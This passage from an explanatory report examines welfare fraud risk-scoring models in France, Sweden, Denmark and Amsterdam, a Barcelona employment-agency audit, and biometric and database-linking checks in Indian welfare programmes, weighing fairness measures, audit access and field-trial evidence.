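Fifteen organisations have since challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF built a new model, put it into use in January 2026 and published its code. Until then, the agency had refused to release the code of any model still in use, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net.

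CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the agency built the model without using gender, nationality, address, earlier checks or contacts with the agency, and trained it on 12,000 randomly chosen files. Rotterdam's training data, by contrast, also included people picked out by anonymous tips and targeted investigations. CNAF's model looks for overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months, which CNAF stresses are usually errors, not fraud. In 2024, only 7% of the 166,000 checks prompted by the previous model ended in a finding of fraud.

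The new documents also give base rates, which the journalists had lacked. In the random sample, 18% of files had such an overpayment. The figure was 42% among households receiving more than €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, and 4% among households earning at least twice the minimum wage. CNAF's plausible explanation is that people who claim the top-up have to declare many kinds of income every three months, so they have more chances to make a mistake, and a larger benefit makes the mistake more expensive.

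The plaintiffs see the same pattern as discrimination against the poor. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) relies on an internal CNAF study from October 2025 that compared the top 5% of scores with all benefit claimants. Single mothers, low-income households, and couples that included a foreigner were over-represented among the top scores under both the old model and the new one. The new model does not use nationality or gender, so leaving out an input doesn't guarantee that the affected group will stop being over-represented.

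According to the claimants, CNAF replied that its own study was not reliable enough to prove discrimination. It also argued that any method of choosing whom to check burdens some groups more than others. Random selection, it said, would mean more checks on people with no income, who make fewer mistakes than those with small, changing incomes. That is a fair point about flagging rates, but to show that the burden is justified, CNAF would also need to publish false positive rates and precision for each group. Its random sample should let it estimate these for the larger groups.

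CNAF now plans to compare the model with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money, and to monitor which groups staff check. In minutes published by CNAF (2025), its ethics committee still warned of a high risk of lawsuits and thought a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

CNAF has also begun to prevent the errors it used to look for. Since March 2025, it has filled in claimants' income forms nationwide with data from employers and other agencies, and it expects far fewer mistakes as a result. Employers' data can also be wrong, as they were in some Robodebt cases, but CNAF's claimants can correct the figure before the agency uses it. However, the new model raises the scores of people who repeatedly lower their income figure by more than €150 a month if a specialist team has not verified the corrections.

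### Outcomes without a model in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for investigation when they claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports began asking for information in October 2021. The agency refused almost everything for three years, including figures it had already published in its annual reports (Lighthouse Reports, *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms*, 2024).

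The journalists then got data from the agency's supervisory body, which had studied the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat people equally. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and included the result of each. The model had chosen 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The journalists could use the random cases to estimate how often each group actually made mistakes, which they could not do in Rotterdam or France.

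Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* gives the results on all three measures.

| Comparison | Flagging rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | over 1.5 times as high | over 1.7 times as high | lower (men's 1.08 times as high) |
| Foreign background compared with Swedish | about 2.5 times as high | 2.4 times as high | 1.20 times as high |
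| No degree compared with a degree | 3.3 times as high | over 3 times as high | 1.19 times as high |
| Income below the median compared with above | 3.0 times as high | over 3 times as high | 1.09 times as high |

The second row shows the measures conflicting in real data. The model was far more likely to flag an honest parent with a foreign background than an honest parent with a Swedish one. But its flags were also more often correct for parents with a foreign background. The agency could correctly cite the precision figures in the model's favor, while its critics could correctly cite the false positive rates against it.

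The first row is harder to defend. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, so different base rates can't explain why the model flagged women so much more often. The model was also slightly less precise for women, so women fared worse on all three measures.

After the supervisory body's criticism, the Social Insurance Agency designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of flagged people is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Women made up 56% of the random sample, so if they were flagged at 1.5 times the men's rate, they would make up about 66% of flagged people, well within the limits. When the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data, only the grouping by education failed the first step. It passed the second, which compares a group's share of flagged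 people with its share of those who had made a mistake, so the model needed no adjustment by the agency's own standard.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that an investigation does not disadvantage anyone, because a human always makes the final decision, and that the model was more accurate than random selection. But parents could wait for their money during an investigation. The agency also had a weak basis for its claims about fraud, because it counted an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, without checking whether the parent had meant to cheat.

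In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry, and its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse Reports article. The agency answered in September that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, since the agency no longer used it and had no plans to bring it back. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, a spokesperson said the agency had withdrawn the model so that it could assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency now receives absence records from employers and expects them to be fairly accurate. The timing suggests that the inquiry helped to end the model's use, but because the agency withdrew the model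 before IMY decided the case, Swedish agencies got no ruling to guide them on the next model.

### Denmark's refusal to release data

Amnesty International spent two years investigating the models of Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits agency. It describes the work in *How We Did It*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. One model, called Really Single, estimates whether people who claim benefits as single live with a partner, partly from "unusual" living arrangements. Another, Model Abroad, scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

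Amnesty received redacted documents and interviewed officials and claimants, but the agency refused to share full code and data or take part in a joint audit. It argued that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit the details. It also said that it held no demographic data on the people it had scored, and that it overwrote its records of high-risk cases.

Amnesty therefore has no figures for how the models' treatment of people varies by group. It concludes that a score for foreign ties discriminates by national origin, and that Really Single risks singling out migrant families who live with several generations in one home. The documents support these conclusions as concerns about the models' design. But foreign ties have some relevance when the aim is to find people who have left the country, and without data on outcomes, nobody can say how often the model is wrong about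 each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) reports that Copenhagen chose to investigate only 13% of the cases that the agency's data unit flagged. The Danish authorities disputed parts of Amnesty's findings.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Rotterdam left its bias check unused, CNAF had never done one, and almost anything would have passed Sweden's test. A defender of risk scores could therefore say these agencies were careless. Amsterdam is a harder case for both critics and defenders, because the city had learned from such failures, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and did most of what experts recommend.

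Every application for welfare in Amsterdam goes to a caseworker, who can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to the investigators while finding a larger share of real errors. The city hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million each year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

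The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a person's score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It judged that more than half of these cases had been worth investigating, but admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. By comparison, caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

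The city also had to choose a measure of fairness, and decided that the share of all members who are wrongly investigated should be the same for each group. This share is *s* × (1 − *p*) in the formula above, so if base rates differ, the groups will have different false positive rates when this share is equal.

The city then ran a test that few agencies carry out. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model.

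| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was about 30% harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. But it was harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by precision, the share of flags that were correct. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data, though some of that difference could come from how investigators had judged the applicants.

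To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between foreign nationality and error, even though nationality was not an input. The gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

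The correction widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not compared. Lighthouse Reports calls the first of these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together.

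For a few months in mid-2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding real errors. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

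Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still states what the city believed before the pilot, that the model treats most groups more equally than current practice and is better than staff at finding suspicious applications.

### Caseworkers and the model on the same task

When the city tested its first model, it also checked its caseworkers for bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the uncorrected model was more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. In the live pilot, the corrected model, like the caseworkers, was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

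Nobody has explained this reversal, and part of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but with so few people, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The staff who judged whether flags were right could also have affected the result. If they cleared women more readily than men, the model would seem to wrongly flag women more often.

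The accuracy comparison also has problems. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The cut-off for flagging an application was also probably too low, because the model was trained on data in which more than half of cases were worth investigating. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The pilot shows that this version of Smart Check failed, but it is weak evidence about how a corrected version would have performed.

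### Whether the city should have continued

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, points out that ending the project was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers it knew were biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold a model to a higher standard than officials, and notes that nobody tried to correct the caseworkers systematically. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

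Others objected to the project itself. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One member, Anke van der Vliet, agreed that the existing process also discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

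Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks it is wrong to judge people by the past behaviour of others. He also objected on technical grounds that a model can treat migrants and women fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one neighbourhood. Each division leaves fewer people to test, so an agency can never check every combination. He is right, but the same problem applies at least as much to caseworkers, whose reasons are harder to examine.

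The two sides are partly answering different questions. More testing could show whether a model makes fewer and more evenly spread mistakes than caseworkers, and on that question de Koning's request was reasonable. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, considers it a political matter whether a city should score everyone who asks for help, and testing could not settle that. The council learned of the project only in the month officials planned to start the pilot. IJmker and her colleagues also wondered whether the money would have been better spent on hiring staff to contact people in person.

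Amsterdam's welfare policy adviser, Harry Bodaar, says the city will not use AI to evaluate applicants again. De Zwart suggests the city could instead build a system to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. CNAF already uses its data to tell people about benefits they may be missing.

### An audit of a whole employment service

Smart Check's auditors concentrated on one model at one step. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026), of the auditing company Eticas, followed candidates through a whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency does not look for fraud, but it also combines software with official judgement. The study covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

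An employer sends in a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms and filters. A commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst shortlists candidates for the employer. Galdón-Clavell divides this process into seven stages and looks for gaps between groups at each stage the data cover.

Women were shortlisted less often than men for some jobs. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the shortlisting rate was 7.4% for women and 9.5% for men. For full-time jobs it was 9.0% and 11.9%. There was no such gap for low-paid or part-time jobs. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, which is not a statistically significant difference, but this comparison is weak because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist. Candidates aged 55 or over did not appear at all,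 although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

Galdón-Clavell could not say what caused these gaps. The data contained no qualifications or work experience, and 24% of records did not give a gender. The company behind TalentClue kept its matching method secret from the auditor and Barcelona Activa. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of when they did so or what search terms they used. The way the data was prepared might even explain why older candidates were missing.

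Men's lead in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate dropped from about 18% to 9%. An auditor who examined only one year would have reported a serious problem in 2017 but a small one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring between audits. Auditing companies such as Eticas could profit from selling such monitoring, but the figures support the recommendation.

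### What access an audit needs

Researchers often divide audit access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can feed cases into a system and see the results. White-box access adds the code and the inner workings of the model. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous audit also needs "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how an organisation built and uses the system. These levels leave out whether the people the system flagged had done anything wrong, which matters a great deal in welfare.

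| Place | Model or code | Outcomes by group | Randomly chosen cases with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Model, code and training data | No | No |
| France | Full code of two old models, later the 2026 model | No, only totals | Only published summaries |
| Sweden | No | Yes | Yes, 1,047 |
| Denmark | Redacted documents | No | No |
| Amsterdam | Several versions of the model and its code | Yes, as totals for each group | No |
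| Barcelona Activa | No | Shortlists, but little on what followed | No |

If an auditor could have only one of these things, outcomes for a random sample would usually be the most useful. An auditor can learn from the model which characteristics raise a score, but needs outcomes to check whether a higher score is deserved, and needs randomly chosen cases to find the errors that the model misses. The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. An agency that deletes gender and nationality from its records to avoid bias, or never collects them, cannot detect that bias.

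The sample has to be fairly large. If 20% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 1,047 cases will estimate that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points, which is good enough for claimants as a whole. For a group that makes up a tenth of claimants, the margin is almost 8 points. CNAF's annual sample of 6,000 would reduce that margin to about 3 points.

Privacy is an obstacle to outside testing, but Amsterdam found a way around it. Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. The newsroom says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier case. The method was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city to report honestly. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An ombudsman or state auditor with a legal right to see the data could avoid relying on the city's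 honesty, but would still face the problem of poor records.

An auditor with access to everything in the table would still depend on the agency's definition of an error. Sweden counted two wrong days as fraud, and Rotterdam's labels did not separate cheating from honest mistakes. If the investigators who supplied the labels were harder on one group, a model that reproduces their judgements will look accurate. The data also contain little about how investigations affect families that have done nothing wrong.

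People missing from the data are even harder to find. Galdón-Clavell could detect the absence of older job seekers only by comparing the agency's records with a survey of the city's workforce. Welfare audits that start from claims similarly miss people who never file one.

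## What field trials show about identity checks and linked databases

When a fingerprint scan fails at a ration shop, nobody opens an investigation, so people who go home without food rarely appear in the records auditors use to test a risk score. Researchers can find them by surveying households, as three economists did in two very large field trials of biometric checks in India. The checks helped claimants in one trial and mostly made things worse in the other.

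### How a fingerprint check works

India's food programme covers about 800 million people, according to MSC's *Will AI take over public policy in India?*. Each household has a ration card and collects cheap or free grain from a licensed dealer. Where a state requires biometric authentication, the household must first link its card to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The government issues this number after recording a person's fingerprints, irises and face.

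At the shop, a member of the household places a finger on the dealer's machine. The machine sends the scan and the person's Aadhaar number to a central database, where software scores how similar the scan is to the fingerprints stored under that number. If the score reaches a set threshold, the dealer can record the sale.

The software can turn away the right person (a false rejection) or let someone else collect in her name (a false acceptance). A higher match threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Age and manual work also wear fingerprints down, so the people most likely to need rations are often the hardest to recognise. The Wire's *Digital exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old who could no longer pass the check after her hands changed with age, and who died without getting her benefits back.

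A customer can also fail an identity check before any comparison takes place, because the network is down or someone has linked the records wrongly. In Andhra Pradesh, a vegetable vendor lost his rations in October 2016 after linking his card to Aadhaar. His name was missing from the card in his village, and his photograph was on a card in a city more than 250 kilometres away, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Fake ration cards or faulty Aadhaar data?*.

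### From one rejected scan to a yearly total

Suppose the 800 million people live in 200 million households, and each household collects its grain once a month. That makes 2.4 billion visits a year. Now assume, purely for illustration, that the software wrongly rejects 1% of attempts. The first attempt then fails on 24 million visits a year. If the failures are random, the share of households with at least one is

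1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

or about 23 million households.

Most of them would still get their grain, because they could try again. The chance of three random failures in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so about 2,400 visits a year would end without grain.

But failures tend to recur in the same households. Suppose 0.5% of households have nobody whose fingerprints the machine can read, and the remaining failures happen by chance. The failure rate on first attempts is still about 1%, but a million households fail every time, so 12 million visits a year end without food however often people try. An agency that publishes only its rejection rate per attempt reveals very little about exclusion. It needs to count the households that leave with nothing, and to give them another way to prove who they are. Dealers generally accept any member listed on the card, so an old person living alone is at greater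 risk than one in a large family.

### The Jharkhand trial

In 2016 the eastern state of Jharkhand let researchers randomise the order in which it introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops. The trial covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the checks early in 87 sub-districts and left the other 45 as a comparison group. The researchers surveyed just under 4,000 households and compared the grain those households had received with the amount the state had sent to dealers. The difference, called leakage, is grain that never reached households.

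*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that identity checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage. They raised the cost of collecting rations, including people's time and wasted trips, by about 17%. The average household received roughly as much food as before, but the value of food received fell by about 10% among the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the trial began.

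If dealers mostly steal by giving real customers too little grain, it makes sense that fingerprint checks had no effect on leakage. A fingerprint can prove that a woman came to the shop, but not that she left with all 35 kilograms she was due. The checks work better against ghost beneficiaries, invented or dead people in whose names someone else collects benefits.

In July 2017 the state began a second use of the sales records, called reconciliation. It reduced each dealer's next delivery by the amount of grain he should still have had in stock. Suppose a dealer serves 100 households entitled to 35 kilograms each. Every month he receives 3,500 kilograms, records sales of 3,000 and secretly sells the other 500. After seven months, the records show 3,500 kilograms in his shop, so the state sends him nothing. His customers find the shop empty, although they did nothing wrong.

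Leakage fell sharply after this change, but so did the amount of food people received. For every 100 rupees the state cut from its deliveries, households lost about 22 rupees' worth of food in the sub-districts that had introduced the checks early, and about 34 in the others. The rest was a reduction in leakage. This evidence is weaker than that from the first part of the trial, because the state began reconciliation everywhere at once, so the researchers had to rely on changes over time. The state suspended reconciliation after about four months.

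Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to rations at some point during the reforms. Some lost it only briefly, but even a month without rations is serious for a family that depends on them. The state could probably have kept much of the saving and avoided much of the harm by writing off the missing stock and counting from zero.

### Why the Andhra Pradesh smartcards worked better

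The same economists had run an earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh, which they published in 2016 as *Building State Capacity*. The state gave people smartcards linked to their fingerprints and used the cards to pay pensions, as well as wages from the rural employment programme, which guarantees paid work to poor households. The trial covered 19 million people in 157 sub-districts. The state introduced the cards early in 112 of them, chosen at random, and later in the other 45.

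Workers in the early areas spent about 20% less time collecting each payment, and their wages arrived sooner. Leakage from the employment programme fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% of spending to about 18%. The government spent no less than before, so workers received money that officials had been stealing. Leakage from pensions, which was much lower to begin with, fell by almost half. The researchers found no loss of access to either programme, and about nine in ten cardholders preferred the new system.

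One important difference was that Jharkhand made the check compulsory for most customers, while officials in Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card. Someone in Andhra Pradesh whose enrolment had gone wrong therefore still got her money. After two years, only about half of the payments in the early areas there used the new system.

The two states also faced different kinds of theft. In Andhra Pradesh, officials had claimed wages for people who hadn't worked, which is harder when somebody has to provide a fingerprint. The new system also changed who paid the workers, as banks hired local agents to pay them in their own villages. In Jharkhand, customers still had to deal with the same shopkeeper.

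These explanations are plausible, but the trials can't show how much each difference mattered, because nobody randomly assigned states to a lenient or a strict design. The trials do show that an accurate scanner is not enough to make a scheme safe. A government also has to decide what happens after a failed scan, and it should know how people are stealing before it buys scanners.

### The official claims about savings

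*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Sukhtankar, Niehaus and Muralidharan, 2022) describes a long controversy between supporters, who credit Aadhaar with large savings, and critics of its effects on claimants. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman said that India had paid out more than $450 billion through direct transfers in eight years and saved nearly $40 billion by cutting out middlemen, according to Biometric Update's *India transforming public finance with digital identity and biometrics*. The saving equals about 9% of the money transferred, but it is unclear how much of it came from Aadhaar, because direct transfers can reduce theft without any biometric check.

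Boston Consulting Group credits Aadhaar-linked payments and biometric checks with reducing leakage by about 12.7%, according to Eastern Mirror's *India's Aadhaar-linked payments cut welfare leakage by 12.7 pc*. The Andhra Pradesh trial found a reduction of 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% to about 18%, which cut leakage by about two-fifths. If the consultancy took its figure from that trial, it understated the effect and credited Aadhaar with the results of an older smartcard that officials never made compulsory.

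When a government calculates savings by counting cancelled benefits, it includes the benefits of eligible people whom officials removed by mistake. Telangana at first described everyone it had removed from its food programme as fraudulent and counted all their cancelled benefits as savings.

### Matching names in Telangana

Fingerprints can help confirm someone's identity but not whether she is poor enough to qualify for aid, so several Indian states link databases to build a profile of each household. Telangana's version, Samagra Vedika, draws on as many as 30 databases covering the state's 30 million residents. The company Posidex built it in 2016 for the police in Hyderabad, and the state began testing it in the subsidised food programme the same year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Families who own a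 car don't qualify for the programme, so the software searches vehicle records for applicants.

These databases share no identity number, and clerks spell the same name in different ways. The software therefore uses a method called entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) explains in three steps. It first discards pairs of records that clearly belong to different people. It then scores the remaining pairs for similarity, apparently using details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. Finally, it groups the records that seem to describe the same person. Such methods usually involve machine learning, and the state says Samagra Vedika uses it, but has not published the details.

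Here too the designers have to choose a threshold for a match. If it is too low, the software links poor families to strangers' cars, and if it is too high, real car owners keep their rations. Amnesty International points out that a state that has paid for such a system needs to show savings, which gives it a reason to prefer a threshold that is too low.

Rare mistakes add up because the software compares so many pairs of records. One million applicants and two million car records make two trillion pairs. If the software wrongly links one pair in a billion, 2,000 families without a car will be recorded as owning one.

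This happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The software had linked her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A charity helped her trace the car to its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then refused her application because, they said, her family earned too much. The journalists found that this was untrue. By January 2024 she had gone without rations for more than seven years. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but often did not.

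Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. Some of these cancellations must have had other causes, since Samagra Vedika did not exist until 2016. The News Minute reported that in April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered officials to check the cancelled cards in the field and said the state should have been more cautious. Of 491,899 people who applied for a new check, officials had processed the applications of 205,734 by July and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

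The state says that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. The 7.5% measures something different, although the journalists treat it as evidence that the true error rate is much higher. It applies to people who asked for a new check, who were probably more likely than others to be eligible. If nobody else was eligible and the rate stayed the same, the state wrongly cancelled about 37,000 cards, or 2% of the 1.9 million the court ordered it to check. If those who never applied were eligible just as often, it wrongly cancelled about 143,000. Bee's experience suggests that the new checks also missed eligible families, so even the higher estimate may be too low.

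Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, replied that the old system of home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said that departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". The corruption concern is serious, but the state has published no data that would let anyone check the accuracy claim.

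Outsiders have tried to test Samagra Vedika. The state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year planning to run invented records through EntityMatch, the commercial product on which the system is based, but gave up because of the price. Even a successful test would have left some doubt, because the state's version may use different settings. The government went on using the technology to issue new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

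### Haryana's family identity scheme

The northern state of Haryana gives each family an eight-digit number, the Parivar Pehchan Patra. Families declare their members and income, and the state checks these declarations against tax returns, public payrolls, crop sales, electricity use and other records. A local committee can also estimate a family's income. Its five members each make a separate estimate, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" then produces the final figure, according to the government's reply to a Haryana Assembly question, *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). The government did not explain the term, which may mean no more than a fixed rule for combining five numbers.

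The scheme's best-known mistake, marking living people as dead, involved no machine learning. When someone dies, a relative reports the death online and enters the dead person's Aadhaar number. Some relatives entered their own number by mistake, and the linked database automatically marked them as dead. The state admits this in Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023), which reports 7,583 requests in about two years to mark someone as alive. Before databases were linked, this mistake would have affected one record, but now it could also stop the person's pension.

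The Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that the state stopped Dhuli Chand's pension when he was 102 because its records said he was dead. His grandson says the family went to district offices at least ten times. In September 2022 Chand dressed as a bridegroom and rode in a mock wedding procession to meet officials, who restored the payments after he had also met a local politician. The investigation also describes a widow who lost her pension because the database listed her and her nine-year-old granddaughter as each having an income of 600,000 rupees (about $7,200). The Tribune describes Bala Devi, who twice swore in writing that she was alive and still did not get her pension back. A district official later said her record was now correct and that he was investigating the cause.

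Haryana has released more figures than Telangana. The Haryana Assembly's other reply, *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), gives the pension figures for February 2023.

| Benefit and date of the figures | Stopped | Restored | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pensions, February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 | 65% |
| Yamunanagar district only | 37,988 | 34,347 | 90% |
| All other districts | 66,667 | 33,267 | 50% |
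| Old-age pensions, August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 | 70% |
| Families' ration cards, early 2023 | 960,235 | 130,068 | 14% |

One district accounts for more than a third of the stopped pensions and half of the restored ones. The state did not explain this, but it looks like one large local mistake that officials then reversed. As with Northern Ireland in the British travel-data match, the overall rate does not show where the problem was. The 14% for ration cards is low partly because it counts only families who asked for a new check within a few months of losing their cards.

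In the August figures, the state had restored 44,050 old-age pensions and still had 19,303 stopped. It said that 17,661 of the pensioners whose payments were still stopped were certainly dead. Excluding these deaths, the state had stopped 45,692 pensions and restored 96% of them. Almost all the scheme's useful findings among old-age pensioners were therefore deaths, which a simple comparison with the death register could also have found. The proof of death also comes from an official register, apparently the one in which relatives had entered the wrong numbers.

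Larger figures can overstate how many people wrongly lost benefits. The Pulitzer Center reports that Haryana stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people in three years because they were "dead", and that several thousand of the elderly people and widows whose pensions it stopped for this reason were alive. Haryana had around 1.75 million old-age pensioners, so it stopped about 5% of these pensions a year. That is a plausible death rate for people over 60, so most of these pensioners had probably died.

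Haryana also defends the scheme by pointing to people who gained from it. The state can use the database to find eligible people who never applied, and by August 2023 it had started old-age pensions for 103,828 of them. The number of ration cards for poor families rose from 2.7 million in January 2022 to almost 3.7 million in August 2023, despite the mass cancellation. Officials also issued nearly 700,000 caste certificates, which had previously required an affidavit and approval from several officials. These totals don't show how many of the new cardholders were eligible, or how much of the increase came from the database. But counting only wrongful removals would be unfair to the scheme.

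Usha Ramanathan, a lawyer and long-standing critic of Aadhaar, writes in *AI for Development* (2026) that India's digital identity projects have no feedback loop and leave people to make the technology work. Haryana does have a way to report mistakes, and by August 2023 it had received 5.3 million correction requests, more than a million of them for new phone numbers. The state had "resolved" 4.7 million of the requests, but it did not say how many it had granted or how long people had waited. Ramanathan's description fits Ram Chander and his wife, a couple in their sixties whom the database listed as dead. They had to keep visiting offices to get one record changed, and waited about six months for their pensions to restart.

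### Face checks in food and employment programmes

Some Indian programmes now check faces, partly because fingerprints fail. In July 2025 Himachal Pradesh became one of the first states to use Aadhaar face recognition at ration shops. Officials cited fingerprint mismatches and undelivered login codes sent by text message as reasons for the change, according to SFLC.in's *Examining the legality of deploying facial recognition technologies*. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, argues that face recognition in welfare is unlawful.

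In the same month, the central government made face checks compulsory for take-home food under its nutrition programme for young children and mothers. A village worker photographs the person collecting the food, and software compares the picture with one taken at enrolment. The programme's app had 89.3 million people registered by May 2026, and about 55 million received food for at least 15 days that month, according to IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). Some registered people may not need or want the food, so the difference between the two figures is not a count of people who were excluded. The government's statement did not include the number of failed face checks, which would help measure exclusion.

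In late 2025, the rural employment programme, which already required supervisors to photograph workers on site, began checking workers' faces against Aadhaar records. A false rejection can cost a worker a day's wages. A face check may well reject fewer manual workers than a fingerprint scanner, but it has other problems, such as poor light, cheap phones and children whose faces change. No trial has yet compared the two in these programmes. The states could run one cheaply by introducing the checks in a random order, as Jharkhand did, and surveying people who receive nothing.

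The government has kept extending such checks. From 1 October 2026 it required an Aadhaar biometric check for subsidised cooking gas (Burt, 2026, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*). On 30 October the minister for village government said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, and he plans to use voter identity cards instead. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) objects that a recent revision of the voter rolls removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people. Many of those people may have died or moved, but if the plan goes ahead, anyone removed by mistake could lose their rations as well as their vote.

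## Experiments on human review of automated advice

Agencies often answer criticism of their systems by saying that an official makes the final decision. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency defended its fraud model this way, according to Lighthouse Reports, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives the same assurance about the model it is testing for Universal Credit reviews. This defence works only if officials can tell when a system is wrong.

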